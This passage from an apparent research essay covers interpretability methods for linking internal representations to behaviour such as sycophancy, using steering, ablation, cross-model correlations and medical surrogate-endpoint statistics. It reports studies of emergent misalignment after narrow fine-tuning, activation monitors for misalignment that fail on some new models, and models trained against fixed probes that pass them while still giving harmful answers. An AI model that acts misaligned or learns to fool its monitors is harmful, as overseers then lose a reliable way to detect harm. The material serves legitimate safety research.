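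Raising the representation in A made it more sycophantic, so the intervention claim is true of A. But the models differ by 40 points in sycophancy, and matching their scores on the representation closed the gap by only 10 points, so the representation accounts for a quarter of it. Between the models, sycophancy differs by 10 points per unit of score, whereas steering A added only 2.5 points per unit.

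This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- A score of 6 means the same strength of representation in both models.
- The steered direction stands for the same concept in both, and adding it changes nothing else that affects the behaviour.
- Matching the averages is enough. If B's scores vary more from prompt to prompt and only very high scores matter, adding 4 to each of A's scores won't reproduce B's pattern.
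- The representation has its effect in the finished model, not earlier during training.

The researcher should also try the reverse. Suppose that lowering B's score to 2 reduces its rate to 35%:

| | Score of 2 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% (unaltered) | 30% (steered up) |
| Model B | 35% (steered down) | 60% (unaltered) |

By this measure the representation accounts for 25 of the 40 points. Both answers are correct. The same change in score has a larger effect in B, perhaps because B's later layers respond to the direction more strongly. We can split the gap into three parts. B's higher score would add 10 points if B were only as responsive as A, other differences between the models add 15 when both have a score of 2, and B's greater responsiveness adds the remaining 15. Economists face the same ambiguity when they divide a wage gap between differences in qualifications and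 in what employers pay for them.

Some disagreement between the two measures can come from using percentages. Raising A's rate of endorsing errors from 20% to 30% multiplies its odds by about 1.7. Dividing B's odds by the same factor would lower its rate by 13 points, to 47%. B's rate fell much further, to 35%, so the models do seem to respond differently. If lowering B's score had no effect, one likely explanation would be a second mechanism in B that can sustain the behaviour on its own.

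With twelve models, a researcher could steer every model to the average score and measure how much the spread in sycophancy shrinks.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine base models with versions trained to reason at length, and measured how much of the gap between them on mathematics benchmarks closed when they steered the base models. In each base model they fitted directions that induce particular reasoning steps, such as checking an intermediate result. They then let the base model write and steered it only at points where the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token.

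The steered base models closed about 76% of the gap to four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap to four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base version can already perform.

The 76% reflects the reasoning model's choices of when to steer and which direction to use, as well as the directions themselves. All four reinforcement-learning models came from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all four imitators came from another, DeepSeek's distilled series. The gap between 76% and 11% could therefore reflect other differences between the projects as well as the type of training.

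### Readable, but not effective

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared decoding and steering in Pythia, a set of language models released with many checkpoints (copies saved during training). Xun tested six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each on four kinds of simple question-answering task. From training step 1,000 of 143,000 onward, a linear probe could decode the target variable almost perfectly at every size, with an AUROC of at least 0.990.

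Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations, measured how far the correct answer's score rose above that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, and compared the results with those for random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the probe's direction did no better or worse than random ones. In four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the correct answer significantly less likely. It helped significantly only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. With 48 tests, about two would look significant by chance.

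Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The results support only the claim that they become readable, because steering had no significant effect at any final checkpoint. A smaller replication in two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

The experiment doesn't show that the models ignore the information. By the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's own outputs separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.909, so the information was reaching the output by some route. A probe can separate the labels well along a direction that later layers don't use. Edits at several layers might also succeed where an edit at one layer fails. Xun reports that stronger edits did not help. For the two largest models, though, the typical effect of a random edit was roughly twice the largest effect of the probe's direction anywhere in the study,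 so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed.

These results also pose a problem for a between-model correlation, because the probe scores varied too little to explain the differences in the models' outputs. The scores were nearly identical in all the models, but at the end of training the outputs' AUROC ranged from about 0.71 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.97 in the 2.8-billion one.

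An important computation can also have a weak score. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, one a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear function. The network classified new inputs perfectly by both, but in the layer just before the output, the linear feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in activations and the nonlinear one for about 5%.

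Part of the reason is that features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance. When researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the difference narrowed. Two models could therefore compute a feature equally reliably but have different scores for it because they learned their features in a different order. Comparing whole patterns of activation has the same weakness. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, although the second could not do half of the first one's task.

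A system can use a concept even when a probe fails to decode it. An extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted result, which gives the right answer when someone with the key decrypts it. A linear probe would find nothing meaningful in the intermediate steps, even though the system is computing with the information the probe is meant to detect. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most practical uses, and nobody suggests that language models work this way.

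### Objections to steering as evidence

Steering can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and its behaviour in that state may be weak evidence about its normal behaviour. Researchers can limit this problem by keeping the score within the range they observe on real prompts. When they ablate a component, they can replace its output with its average output instead of zero. They can also insert activations recorded on a different real prompt.

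Swapping in real activations brings a different difficulty, as *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows. The study examines models that mention several candidate answers while reasoning. The researchers first tried steering, but a check on their apparatus failed, so they drew no causal conclusion, as they had planned for that case. They then replaced the whole layer-20 state just before the model mentioned one candidate with the state from just before it mentioned another. They point out that such a swap is almost guaranteed to succeed, because the state just before a word must contain whatever later layers need to produce that word. The swap therefore can't isolate a variable for the model's decision.

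A second worry is that a vector that raises deference might also make the model vaguer or less coherent, which a grader could mistake for sycophancy. Researchers usually reject steering strengths that produce too many incoherent answers, and compare the results with those from other vectors of similar size. These checks catch general damage to the model, but they are less useful when the vector also adds a coherent trait, such as a tendency to give short answers.

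Ablation can miss redundant components. If either of two components can produce a behaviour alone, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them singly will conclude that neither matters. Removing both would reveal their role, but the researcher has to suspect the second component first. Lampinen and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a strong intervention on one feature overwhelms the contributions of others, making that feature look like the only cause. They add that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools that favour easily detected features. A successful intervention therefore confirms one cause without showing how many others there are.

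### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) combined comparisons between models with interventions inside them. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction the next time "Mrs" appears.

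Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it sees more of a text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In many models, induction heads appeared during the short period of training when in-context learning improved sharply.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that something else could have caused both the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning. Models might have been learning at the same time to combine information across layers, which induction heads need and other mechanisms may need too. So the researchers altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models, which normally can't form them, then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models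 acquired it earlier. When the researchers removed individual heads from small models, in-context learning dropped most for induction heads.

They graded their evidence separately for different kinds of model:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with other layers too | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
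| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The weakest grades are for large models, where Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and relied mainly on correlation. Later work revised the claim for those models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs compactly encode the task illustrated by the examples in a prompt. They measured how often a model performed a task correctly after seeing ten examples.

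Removing induction heads reduced accuracy, but some heads score fairly high both as induction heads and as function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function vector heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell no more than it did when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads but keeping the strongest induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. Much of the apparent effect of induction heads therefore came from heads that also acted as function vector heads.

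The result also depended on which outcome was measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, and on that measure induction heads still had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, because predicting late tokens better is a different ability from learning from a few examples.

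Yin and Steinhardt found similar induction scores in small and large models, but removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy less in larger models, so the score doesn't track how much a model depends on these heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a related mismatch in eight small open models. Ablation implicated the top induction head in copying from context, but the correlation across models between the highest induction score and the gain from context was 0.57, which is not significant with so few models (p = 0.139). The induction scores ranged only from 0.869 to 0.978, so a correlation would have been hard to detect even if every model relied on its induction heads.

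### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave maliciously on unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied it by fine-tuning copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in several fields. Because the copies share a starting model and were measured with the same sparse autoencoder, their scores can be compared without most of the problems that arise between unrelated models.

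They proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen in nine misaligned copies.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most increased misalignment, using only strengths at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
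3. They subtracted those ten features from misaligned copies, which reduced the misalignment.

The most effective feature responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Its rise during fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones, but this is less impressive because the team had searched for features that rose in some of the same misaligned copies. The steering experiments are better evidence that the feature affects behaviour.

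The toxic persona feature doesn't account for the whole difference between the models. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its factual answers less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm feature could make them less accurate. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned copy. In some copies, a rise in the toxic persona feature's activity was also not enough to produce measurable misalignment. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were incorrect, but misalignment did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

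In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. About 20% of the features they selected induced misalignment when steered. To check for side effects, they also steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from those that had shifted most during fine-tuning. Among coherent responses, the highest misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones.

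How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it would steer the model, so a researcher who ranked features by how much they differed between the aligned and misaligned models would have learned little about which ones control the behaviour.

Steering with the strongest feature, which was in Gemma 3 27B, raised misalignment to 62%, while fine-tuning the same model had produced at most 35%. The steering figure is higher because Vetter and colleagues looked for the strength that caused the most misalignment while keeping answers coherent. It therefore doesn't measure the feature's share of the gap in misalignment between the aligned and fine-tuned models. To measure that, they would have needed to steer the aligned model only until the feature reached its activation level in the fine-tuned one.

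Steering with the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned versions, but steering with other features did. Strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's role reduced the misalignment of a Llama model trained on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%. This shows that strengthening the feature can suppress the misalignment, but not that a fall in the feature caused it.

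### Experiments on whole models

Researchers can experiment on whole models by assigning fine-tuning at random. In the sycophancy study, they could make 40 copies of one base model, train a random half on approval ratings and train the rest for equally long on neutral text. Suppose the copies trained on approval ratings then average 2 points higher on the deference score and 30 points higher on sycophancy. Because the training was assigned at random, the researchers can attribute both differences to the training, apart from random variation.

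They still can't attribute the 30 points to the score. Training on approval ratings could also teach a model to avoid conflict or to imitate the user's opinions, and either might raise sycophancy without involving the measured direction. Dividing 30 by 2 gives the effect of one unit of score only if the training affects sycophancy in no other way. Steering helps to test this. If lowering the score by 2 in the trained copies removes 12 of the 30 points, the training probably produced the other 18 in other ways, under the same assumptions as the comparison of models A and B.

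Researchers could instead penalise the deference direction itself during training. The model might then learn to carry the same information along another direction, so unchanged behaviour would not prove that the representation had been irrelevant. Also, 40 copies of one base model provide only one case for judging whether other base models would respond the same way.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether models need strong induction heads to develop other kinds of in-context learning. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they ignored errors on any token that the model could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text, which removed 32% of the tokens from the training signal. That model developed fewer and weaker induction heads.

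At step 5,000, the model with weaker induction heads copied random sequences correctly 13% of the time, against 94% for the model trained normally. Şahin and colleagues also trained a third model, for which they ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random. It scored 94% too, so the loss of training signal alone did not cause the drop. On 34 tasks whose answers the model can't simply copy, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, the two main models did about equally well (19.5% with the altered training and 20.6% with ordinary training). When the researchers made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples, the model with weaker induction heads did better, by 22.1% to 15.1%.

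The main comparison has only one training run per method, so some of the difference could be chance, although the researchers also trained a few supplementary models. The altered training weakened induction heads without eliminating them, which leaves open whether a model needs at least a few. Researchers can also combine the two levels by training models differently and then ablating parts of each one. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does this for four training curricula at three model sizes, and compares removing induction heads with removing the same number of random heads. This design can show whether a curriculum that strengthens the heads also makes the model depend on them more.

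Checkpoints from one training run offer an easier comparison. They share a developer, an architecture and a source of training data, so differences in these can't explain why the score and the behaviour rise together. But almost everything improves during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. Olsson and colleagues also warn that with only about 15 checkpoints for a large model, two changes can seem to coincide because no checkpoint falls between them.

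The order of events during training can rule out some explanations, since a representation that appears after a behaviour can't have started it. Order is less reliable for identifying the cause. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, just as few-shot accuracy began to improve, while function vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000. Timing alone would suggest that induction heads were responsible, but ablation shows that the larger models, once fully trained, rely mainly on function vector heads for few-shot tasks. Induction heads may have started the improvement before function vector heads took over, which would fit both results. Yin and Steinhardt found some support for this, because many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

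Researchers also need to check that the checkpoints differ. Xun compared the files' contents and found that a widely copied set of Pythia-2.8B checkpoints had the same weights under different step numbers. Anyone who plotted those files as separate checkpoints would have counted one model several times.

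## Using the correlation to predict how a new model will behave

If deference scores reliably correlate with sycophancy, a developer may be able to use them to screen new models without knowing why the two are related. Measuring sycophancy requires generating many answers and grading them, whereas computing the score only requires running the prompts through the model. The developer can then keep the full sycophancy test for models with high scores. This screening works even if the score is only a by-product of sycophancy, provided the relationship found in earlier models also holds in the new one.

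Knowing the mechanism can still help with prediction. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used activations to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. On unfamiliar kinds of input, features with a causal role in the behaviour predicted this better than features chosen without regard to cause. Their result is about new inputs, though, and a new model is a larger change.

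### The margin of error for one new model

Suppose that across the twelve models the deference score and sycophancy correlate at 0.8, and that the models endorse 40% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For a thirteenth model with an average score, the regression line predicts 40%. A 95% prediction interval shows how far off that could be:

ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²)

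Here ŷ is the prediction, x is the new model's score, s is the typical distance of the models from the line (about 9.4 points) and t is 2.23 for twelve models. The interval runs from 18% to 62%. Without the score, it would run from about 6% to 74%, so a correlation of 0.8 narrows it by only about a third.

Researchers often draw a much narrower band around the line, here about 6 points either way at the average score. That band describes the average behaviour of many models with the same score. The 1 under the square root represents a single model's departure from the line, which more data can't reduce, so even with thousands of models, the margin for a new one would be about 18 points.

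Screening works better for models with extreme scores. If a new model scores two standard deviations above average, the prediction is 64%, with an interval from 39% to 89%, which is enough to justify the full test.

### Leaving out a whole family

The formula assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the twelve and that they are independent, and related models count as fewer independent cases. Predicting each model from the other eleven doesn't solve this, because a model's siblings remain in the data. Leave-one-family-out testing removes them too:

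1. Set aside every model from one family.
2. Using only the other families, choose the layer and the direction and fit the regression.
3. Predict the behaviour of the models set aside, and record the errors.
4. Repeat for each family.

The errors should be in percentage points. If the predictions for three models are 50%, 60% and 70% and the true rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is 40 points too high. It also helps to compare the errors with those from simpler predictions, such as the average rate among the remaining models or a regression on model size. In Holmström and colleagues' multilingual study, parameter count, which takes no extra work to obtain, ordered the models within families at least as well as the internal measure did.

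Five families give only five tests. If the families' average errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, a rough 95% interval for a sixth family's average error extends about 30 points either side of their mean.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a long experience of replacing a slow measurement with a quick one. A cancer trial may need a decade to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that can stand in for survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "no treatment effect" is also a valid test of "no treatment effect" on the real outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists the conditions researchers usually check:

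1. The treatment affects the real outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome correlate.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant remaining effect on the outcome.

The fourth condition requires the surrogate to capture the whole treatment effect. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that one trial rarely has enough patients to establish this, because an effect the surrogate misses can be real without being statistically significant. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* states that the criteria also do not account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

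In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed using several randomised trials and separating two kinds of association. In its simplest form, for patient i in trial j, their model is

surrogate: Sᵢⱼ = μⱼ + αⱼZᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

outcome: Tᵢⱼ = νⱼ + βⱼZᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. The individual-level association is the correlation between ε and δ. It is high if patients who do unusually well on the surrogate also do unusually well on the outcome. The trial-level association is how well αⱼ, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, predicts βⱼ, its effect on the outcome, across trials. Each trial supplies one point, and researchers report the result as R², the share of variation in βⱼ that αⱼ accounts for.

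A measure can predict patients' outcomes even when treatments' effects on that measure hardly predict their effects on the outcomes. For example, some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If a pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the tissue removed, doctors call this a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response later had recurrences and other adverse events at 0.44 times the rate of those without one. But across the trials, the treatments' effects on complete response hardly predicted their effects on those later events (R² = 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

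Critics objected that there were only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed molecular subtypes of the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response as evidence for accelerated approval of a drug but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a marker can track outcomes in patients and fail in this way, and each has a counterpart in AI:

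- The treatment may affect survival by other routes, such as lethal side effects. Fine-tuning can likewise change sycophancy without going through the deference direction.
- Low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment. Model size or training on approval ratings could similarly affect both the score and the behaviour.
- Doctors may treat patients more aggressively when the surrogate looks bad, which evens out survival. A developer who sees a high deference score might retrain the model before release, and the original score would then be a poor guide to the released model.

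Surrogates sometimes predict the outcome they stand in for. In eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, survival without recurrence correlated with overall survival at 0.90 across patients, and the trial-level R² was 0.85 after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. A good surrogate can also stop predicting well. For advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed had a trial-level R² of 0.98 in ten trials from a period when patients had few further treatments, but only 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials.

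### Correlating changes with changes

A between-model correlation resembles the individual-level association because both compare cases that differ in many ways besides the one of interest. The counterpart of the trial-level association is a correlation of changes. Researchers fine-tune models in various ways, measure how much each run changes the representation score and the behaviour, and correlate the changes. If a model's behaviour is aⱼ + b·xⱼ, where xⱼ is its representation score and aⱼ is a constant specific to the model, then the change in its behaviour is b·Δxⱼ. The constant drops out, along with anything else about the model that training doesn't change.

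Scores and behaviour can be positively correlated across models even when changes in them are negatively correlated. Suppose three models have scores of 2, 5 and 8 and endorse 20%, 50% and 80% of errors. After fine-tuning, the scores are 3, 5 and 7 and the rates are 15%, 50% and 85%. The levels correlate perfectly both before and after, but the changes correlate at −1. A developer who relied on the levels would expect the first model to become more sycophantic because its score rose, but it became less sycophantic.

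Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured how fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations of seven concepts. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, using either supervised training on worked solutions or reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They also tried supervised training with a penalty for departing from the original model. For each concept, they measured the distance between the fine-tuned model's average activations for examples that show the concept and for examples that do not, and divided it by the same distance in the original model.

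| Concept | Correlation between change in separation and change in behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotyping | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination with other AIs | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

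Elcock and colleagues suggest that a negative correlation may mean that a direction encodes the absence of a behaviour, or that the behavioural measure is scored in the opposite direction. A developer can use a stable correlation of either sign, but would have to learn the sign separately for each concept.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because their widths correspond to about 20 independent points per concept, but the points come from only four original models. The correlations also pool two training methods. Supervised training moved the behavioural measures by 4.96 points on average, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning, and it also changed the representations more. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect only which method a run used, which a developer already knows.

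### Pooling different kinds of change

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyses this pooling problem for companies that build products on language models. The paper concerns evaluation scores, not activations, but its algebra applies to any measurement taken before and after a change. A company revises a prompt or swaps the model, sees its evaluation score rise, and wants to know whether users will benefit without running an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. An evaluation has trial-level surrogacy for a class of changes if, across that class, the effects on the evaluation predict the effects on users. The company needs the probability

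P(τ_Y ≤ 0 | X = x)

that the true effect on users, τ_Y, is zero or negative, given an observed change of x in the evaluation. A benchmark that ranks different models as people do, which is closer to a between-model correlation, does not supply this probability.

Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's conditions may not show whether a change will help or harm users. In one of Schultzberg's proofs, every change affects the outcome only through the surrogate, but a higher surrogate value helps users under half of the changes and harms them under the other half. The size of the improvement in the surrogate doesn't show which half a change belongs to.

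Pooling can also create surrogacy that exists in no single class. Suppose two classes of change are equally common, and within each class the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Both effects average −3 in the first class and +3 in the second. The pooled covariance is then 9 and each pooled variance is 10, so R² is 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81. The arithmetic is the same as in the pooling equation for models and prompts, with classes of change as the groups.

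Schultzberg also simulated two classes of changes, meant to resemble prompt revisions and model swaps, with R² values of 0.72 and 0.02. Pooling the two classes gave an R² of 0.27, which is wrong for both. A rule fitted to the pooled data was meant to keep harmful releases below 5%. In the class with the lower R², it released 9.8% of the changes, and 10.6% of those were not beneficial. A rule fitted to that class alone sent every change to an A/B test.

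Schultzberg proposes two tests. The first fits a separate slope for each class and checks whether the slopes are equal. The second predicts the effects of held-out changes and regresses the actual effects on the predictions, which should give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The example with an R² of 0.81 would pass the first test, because the slope is zero in both classes. It would also pass the second if the held-out changes came from the same mixture. It would fail the second test if that test were run within each class, because the predictions would vary but the effects would not vary with them. In Elcock and colleagues' data, the equivalent is to test the predictions separately for each training method.

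A company that uses a score to decide which tests to skip also stops learning how the skipped cases turn out. Schultzberg simulated a product whose developers start making changes that raise the evaluation score without helping users. The share of releases that were not beneficial rose to 31%, against a promised limit of 10%, and monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Testing a random 40% of the changes that would otherwise have been released untested revealed it in 96% of runs. A developer who screens models by their activations could similarly give the full behavioural test to a random share of those that pass.

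### Carrying a monitor to another model

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a screen of this kind and tested it on new datasets and new models. They found directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They regularly ran 115 neutral prompts during fine-tuning and recorded how far the average activations had moved along each direction. They then used a regression on these seven numbers to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers to 72 open-ended questions. They called a checkpoint dangerous if that rate exceeded 6%.

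The regression was fitted for each model on four fine-tuning datasets and tested on three others. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A predictor based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether the monitor only detects that training has happened. They trained copies of each model on the same questions about extreme sports, with either reckless or sensible answers. Training on the sensible answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

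The predictor's accuracy depended heavily on the data used to fit it. When the researchers withheld every dataset of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints from those datasets. When they also withheld the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%, because the remaining data contained almost no dangerous checkpoints for three of the four models.

The monitor was tested on two larger models that had not been used to fit it, each with 14 billion parameters. It transferred well to Phi-4, although the fitting data included no models from that family. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the version that had previously worked best missed every dangerous checkpoint, even though the fitting data included a smaller Qwen 2.5 model. A simpler linear version missed 34.5%. After refitting on Qwen 14B's own fine-tuning runs, the first version missed 16.4%, but refitting requires the behavioural tests that the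 monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. Two models are too few to show how often transfer fails, but the Qwen result shows that a monitor can fail on a new model even when the fitting data includes a model from the same family.

Predictions can also be in the right order but on the wrong scale. Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to runs that trained only a small set of added weights. When they applied it to runs that trained all the weights, it still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.92 to 0.93) but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at the original threshold. A study that reported only a correlation would not have revealed these misses.

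### Training on the score itself

A developer might also train a model to lower its score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that readily answer harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and Mistral 7B. The researchers fitted probes to distinguish harmful from harmless answers, then trained each model to move its activations to the side the probes classify as harmless.

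When the probes were kept fixed during training, the models learned to pass them without changing their behaviour much. The training loss fell to zero, which means the probes scored every part of the answers as harmless by a safe margin, but the answers' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A regression fitted before this training would have predicted that the models were harmless.

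When the researchers kept refitting the probes during training, harmfulness fell substantially, but the models refused outright at most 1% of the time. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and a large share of other answers were disrupted text. The same method raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type, and its answers stayed coherent.

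New probes fitted after training separated harmful from harmless texts about as well as those fitted to the original models (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90, against 0.88 and 0.89). This is useful for monitoring the models, but the AUROC would be useless for screening them, because it hardly changed when the behaviour did. It measures whether a model distinguishes harmful from harmless text, which a model can do equally well whether or not it writes harmful text itself.

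The training method matters too. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to choose the least and most toxic of five answers and trained Gemma-3-1B to prefer the least toxic one. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.977. The probe only selected texts, so the training did not directly reward the model for moving its activations across the probe's boundary.

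A score can lose accuracy even if nobody trains on it. When Wehner and Fritz chose the answers with an ordinary text classifier instead, toxicity fell to 11%. The AUROC of probes they had fitted beforehand dropped to 0.866, and newly fitted probes reached only 0.770. They ran each experiment once, on one small model, so the size of this drop is uncertain.
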